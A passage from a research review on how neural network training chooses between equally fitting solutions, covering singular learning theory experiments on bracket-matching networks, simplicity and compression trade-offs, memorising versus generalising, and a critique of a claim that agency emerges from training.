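To find suitable strings, they examined 30 trained networks and estimated how each network's coefficient would change if a given string became more common. Two types stood out. "Almost nested" strings such as `(())))`, which are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, seemed to raise the coefficient of nesting. "Almost equal" strings such as `))((((` seemed to raise the coefficient of counting. These have two extra brackets of one type, and for most of their length the running count has more closing brackets than opening ones. Both rules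 reject both types, so adding more of them keeps the training data consistent with either rule.

Wang and Murfet then trained 100 new three-layer networks on each mix of strings, using 10 random starts and 10 orders of the data. Networks that nest reject the conflict strings and networks that count accept them:

| Training strings | Predicted shift | Average share of conflict strings rejected |
|---|---|---|
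| Original mix | | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | towards counting | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | towards nesting | 49.7% |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction, and the first eliminated nesting completely. But when Wang and Murfet measured the coefficients of 15 networks on each mix, only one change matched their prediction. The "almost nested" strings raised the coefficient of nesting and barely affected that of counting. The "almost equal" strings should have raised the coefficient of counting, but they lowered both coefficients, and that of nesting by more. Nesting still gained relative to counting, but not for the reason they had planned. They suggest that they changed the data too much for an estimate based on small changes to be accurate.

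This is the most direct evidence that volume affects which of two well-fitting solutions a network learns, but there are other possible explanations. Extra strings that are awkward for nesting may make it slower to learn, so that more networks settle on counting before nesting forms. The extra strings may also leave nesting networks with a slightly higher loss, even when those networks make no mistakes. The theory treats the two losses as equal, and a tiny difference could outweigh the coefficients.

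The theory also doesn't easily explain why networks trained on the original strings learned different rules. If two solutions have equal losses, the odds between them are about n, the number of training examples, raised to the power of the gap in their coefficients. With a million examples, a gap of 1 gives odds of a million to one, and a gap of only 0.05 gives odds of two to one. So either the coefficients of counting and nesting happened to be almost the same, or the rule a network learned depended partly on its starting weights and the order of its data.

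### Where gradient descent differs from Bayesian sampling

Wang and Murfet say their reasoning assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions Bayesian sampling favours, which is an unproven hypothesis. In support, they cite Mingard and colleagues, who found a close match between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling, though later research on the volume hypothesis had more mixed results. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

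Under some conditions, and given enough time, the random choice of batches in gradient descent moves the weights around roughly as Bayesian sampling would. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and noise that varies slowly across weight space. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) points out that networks with certain common building blocks would need a separate theory. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the Bayesian theory to reinforcement learning, which trained the Sokoban planners, but describes the theory's link to ordinary gradient descent as a conjecture even for supervised learning.

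Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling differ clearly on the path-star task. Frydenlund's networks were still guessing the first step after 100 million examples. At about 0.69 nats per example, this adds up to 69 million nats in favour of tracing the arm. To cancel that out, the coefficient for tracing would have to exceed the coefficient for guessing by almost four million. In such small networks, Bayesian sampling would almost certainly have found the tracing solution, if the networks could represent it, but gradient descent didn't.

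Hubinger and colleagues anticipated this problem, which they call reachability. A search algorithm may need many parts in place before it helps at all, so search could occupy more of parameter space than a rule of thumb and still appear less often in trained networks.

### When the simpler solution fits worse

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) studies how networks trade simplicity against fit. It treats learning as an attempt to send the training data in as short a message as possible. The message describes a solution and lists corrections for whatever the solution gets wrong. A more complicated solution takes longer to describe, so it shortens the message only if it shortens the list of corrections by more than it lengthens the description.

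For example, suppose search takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the greedy rule, and the rule fails in 2% of training mazes, with each failure adding 5 bits to the total description. Search then saves an average of 0.1 bits per maze, so it makes up for its extra 1,000 bits after 10,000 mazes. If the rule never fails, search never makes up for them, however many mazes there are. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks on a partly artificial benchmark moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor would.

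Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found a similar trade-off between memorising and generalising. In one of their three tasks, a transformer sees coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next one. Training uses D urns, each with a different mix of colours. The transformer can memorise all the urns and work out which one the balls came from, or it can estimate the mix from only the balls drawn so far. The memorising strategy takes longer to describe as D grows, but it nearly always predicts the training data better.

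Wurgaft and colleagues modelled the log odds of memorising after N training steps as

γN^(1−α) × (loss gap) − (complexity gap)

To measure complexity, they compressed the code and data for each method with ordinary file-compression programs and raised the compressed size to a power β. The complexity gap is the difference between the two results, multiplied by ln 2. They fitted three numbers, α, β and γ, across the checkpoints of 11 training runs. The resulting formula predicted the transformers' outputs very accurately, accounting for 97% of the variation on a linear regression task.

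The formula also explains why transformers often generalise early in training and memorise later. At first the complexity gap outweighs memorising's advantage in loss, but that advantage builds up until it exceeds the gap. If α is 0.5, doubling the complexity gap makes the switch to memorising happen four times as late.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) observed the same switch and explained it using the local learning coefficient. Their transformers first approached a general method for regression, then moved towards a more complex solution that memorised the training tasks and had a lower loss.

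Varied training therefore favours a compact general method over a large store of answers, at least for a while, as we would expect from Hubinger and colleagues' argument. But Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with wider layers penalised complexity less and memorised more. If this holds for larger models, it supports Vendrov's view that oversized networks are under little pressure to be compact. Neither the general method nor the memorising one involves searching for a plan. Because the two methods differ in loss, these experiments measure how much extra loss simplicity can outweigh.

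### Simplicity in favour of habit

A bias towards simplicity can also work against planning. In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) built an agent from two recurrent networks. One learns the agent's default behaviour, with a penalty on the network's complexity. The other chooses the agent's actions, with a penalty for departing from the default.

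Moskovitz and colleagues trained this agent on a two-step task in which the transitions sometimes reversed. With some settings, the network with the complexity penalty acted like a habit learner while the other acted like a planner. The habit was simpler, and planning earned slightly more reward, so each network learned the method that suited its objective. But they had to choose the settings carefully. Other settings produced mixtures, and sometimes the penalised network looked like the planner. They also identified planning from the agent's pattern of choices, but other strategies can produce similar patterns.

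Davidovich and Ringel (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* that transformers are biased against algorithms that take many steps. They define a transformer as having captured a task if, after training on small problems, it can handle larger ones with only a few more examples, the number of which may grow no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size.

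They prove that this is impossible for infinitely wide transformers when the number of steps a task requires grows faster than roughly the cube of its size, or roughly the square under a further assumption. In their experiments, transformers captured sorting and finding a short string in a longer one, but not finding the shortest path in a graph, even with 40 layers.

Ordinary search can find a shortest path among T points in about T² steps, which is within the limit, so the limit doesn't explain this failure. Davidovich and Ringel acknowledge that a task within the limit may still be impossible to capture. The abstract of an earlier version of their paper, *Algorithmic Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, listed "search" among the simpler tasks that transformers can learn. The revised abstract lists string matching instead, so the earlier wording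 is not evidence that transformers readily learn to search for plans.

### A claim that agency probably emerges

In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) makes the much stronger claim that agency has a high probability of emerging on its own when large models are trained. Kapelko describes an agent as a system that balances curiosity (seeking out what it can't yet predict) with empowerment (keeping many options open), expresses this balance as a function, and argues that the function is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped). Networks can approximate smooth functions efficiently and gradient descent can minimise convex ones quickly, so Kapelko concludes that training will probably produce agents.

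The conclusion doesn't follow. The argument shows at most that training would go well if engineers used this function as the loss, and they normally use a different one, such as the error in predicting the next word. The squared difference between a room's temperature and 20 degrees is also smooth and convex, but that is no reason to expect language models to learn to regulate temperature.

The mathematics has problems too. A loss that is convex in a network's outputs is generally not convex in its weights, which gradient descent changes. Empowerment is defined as a maximum, and the maximum of smooth functions need not be smooth. For example, the larger of x and −x has a sharp corner at zero.

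Kapelko also estimates that a network with 20 layers and 10 billion weights could approximate the function to within 10⁻³⁶⁰. The estimate uses a theorem about the minimum number of weights needed for a given accuracy, so it doesn't guarantee that 10 billion are enough. Even a correct estimate would only show that a network can represent the function.

Kapelko reports no training experiments and doesn't compare agency with other solutions that would fit the same data. The experiments on simplicity did train networks, but none measured how often training produces search when another method fits the data equally well.
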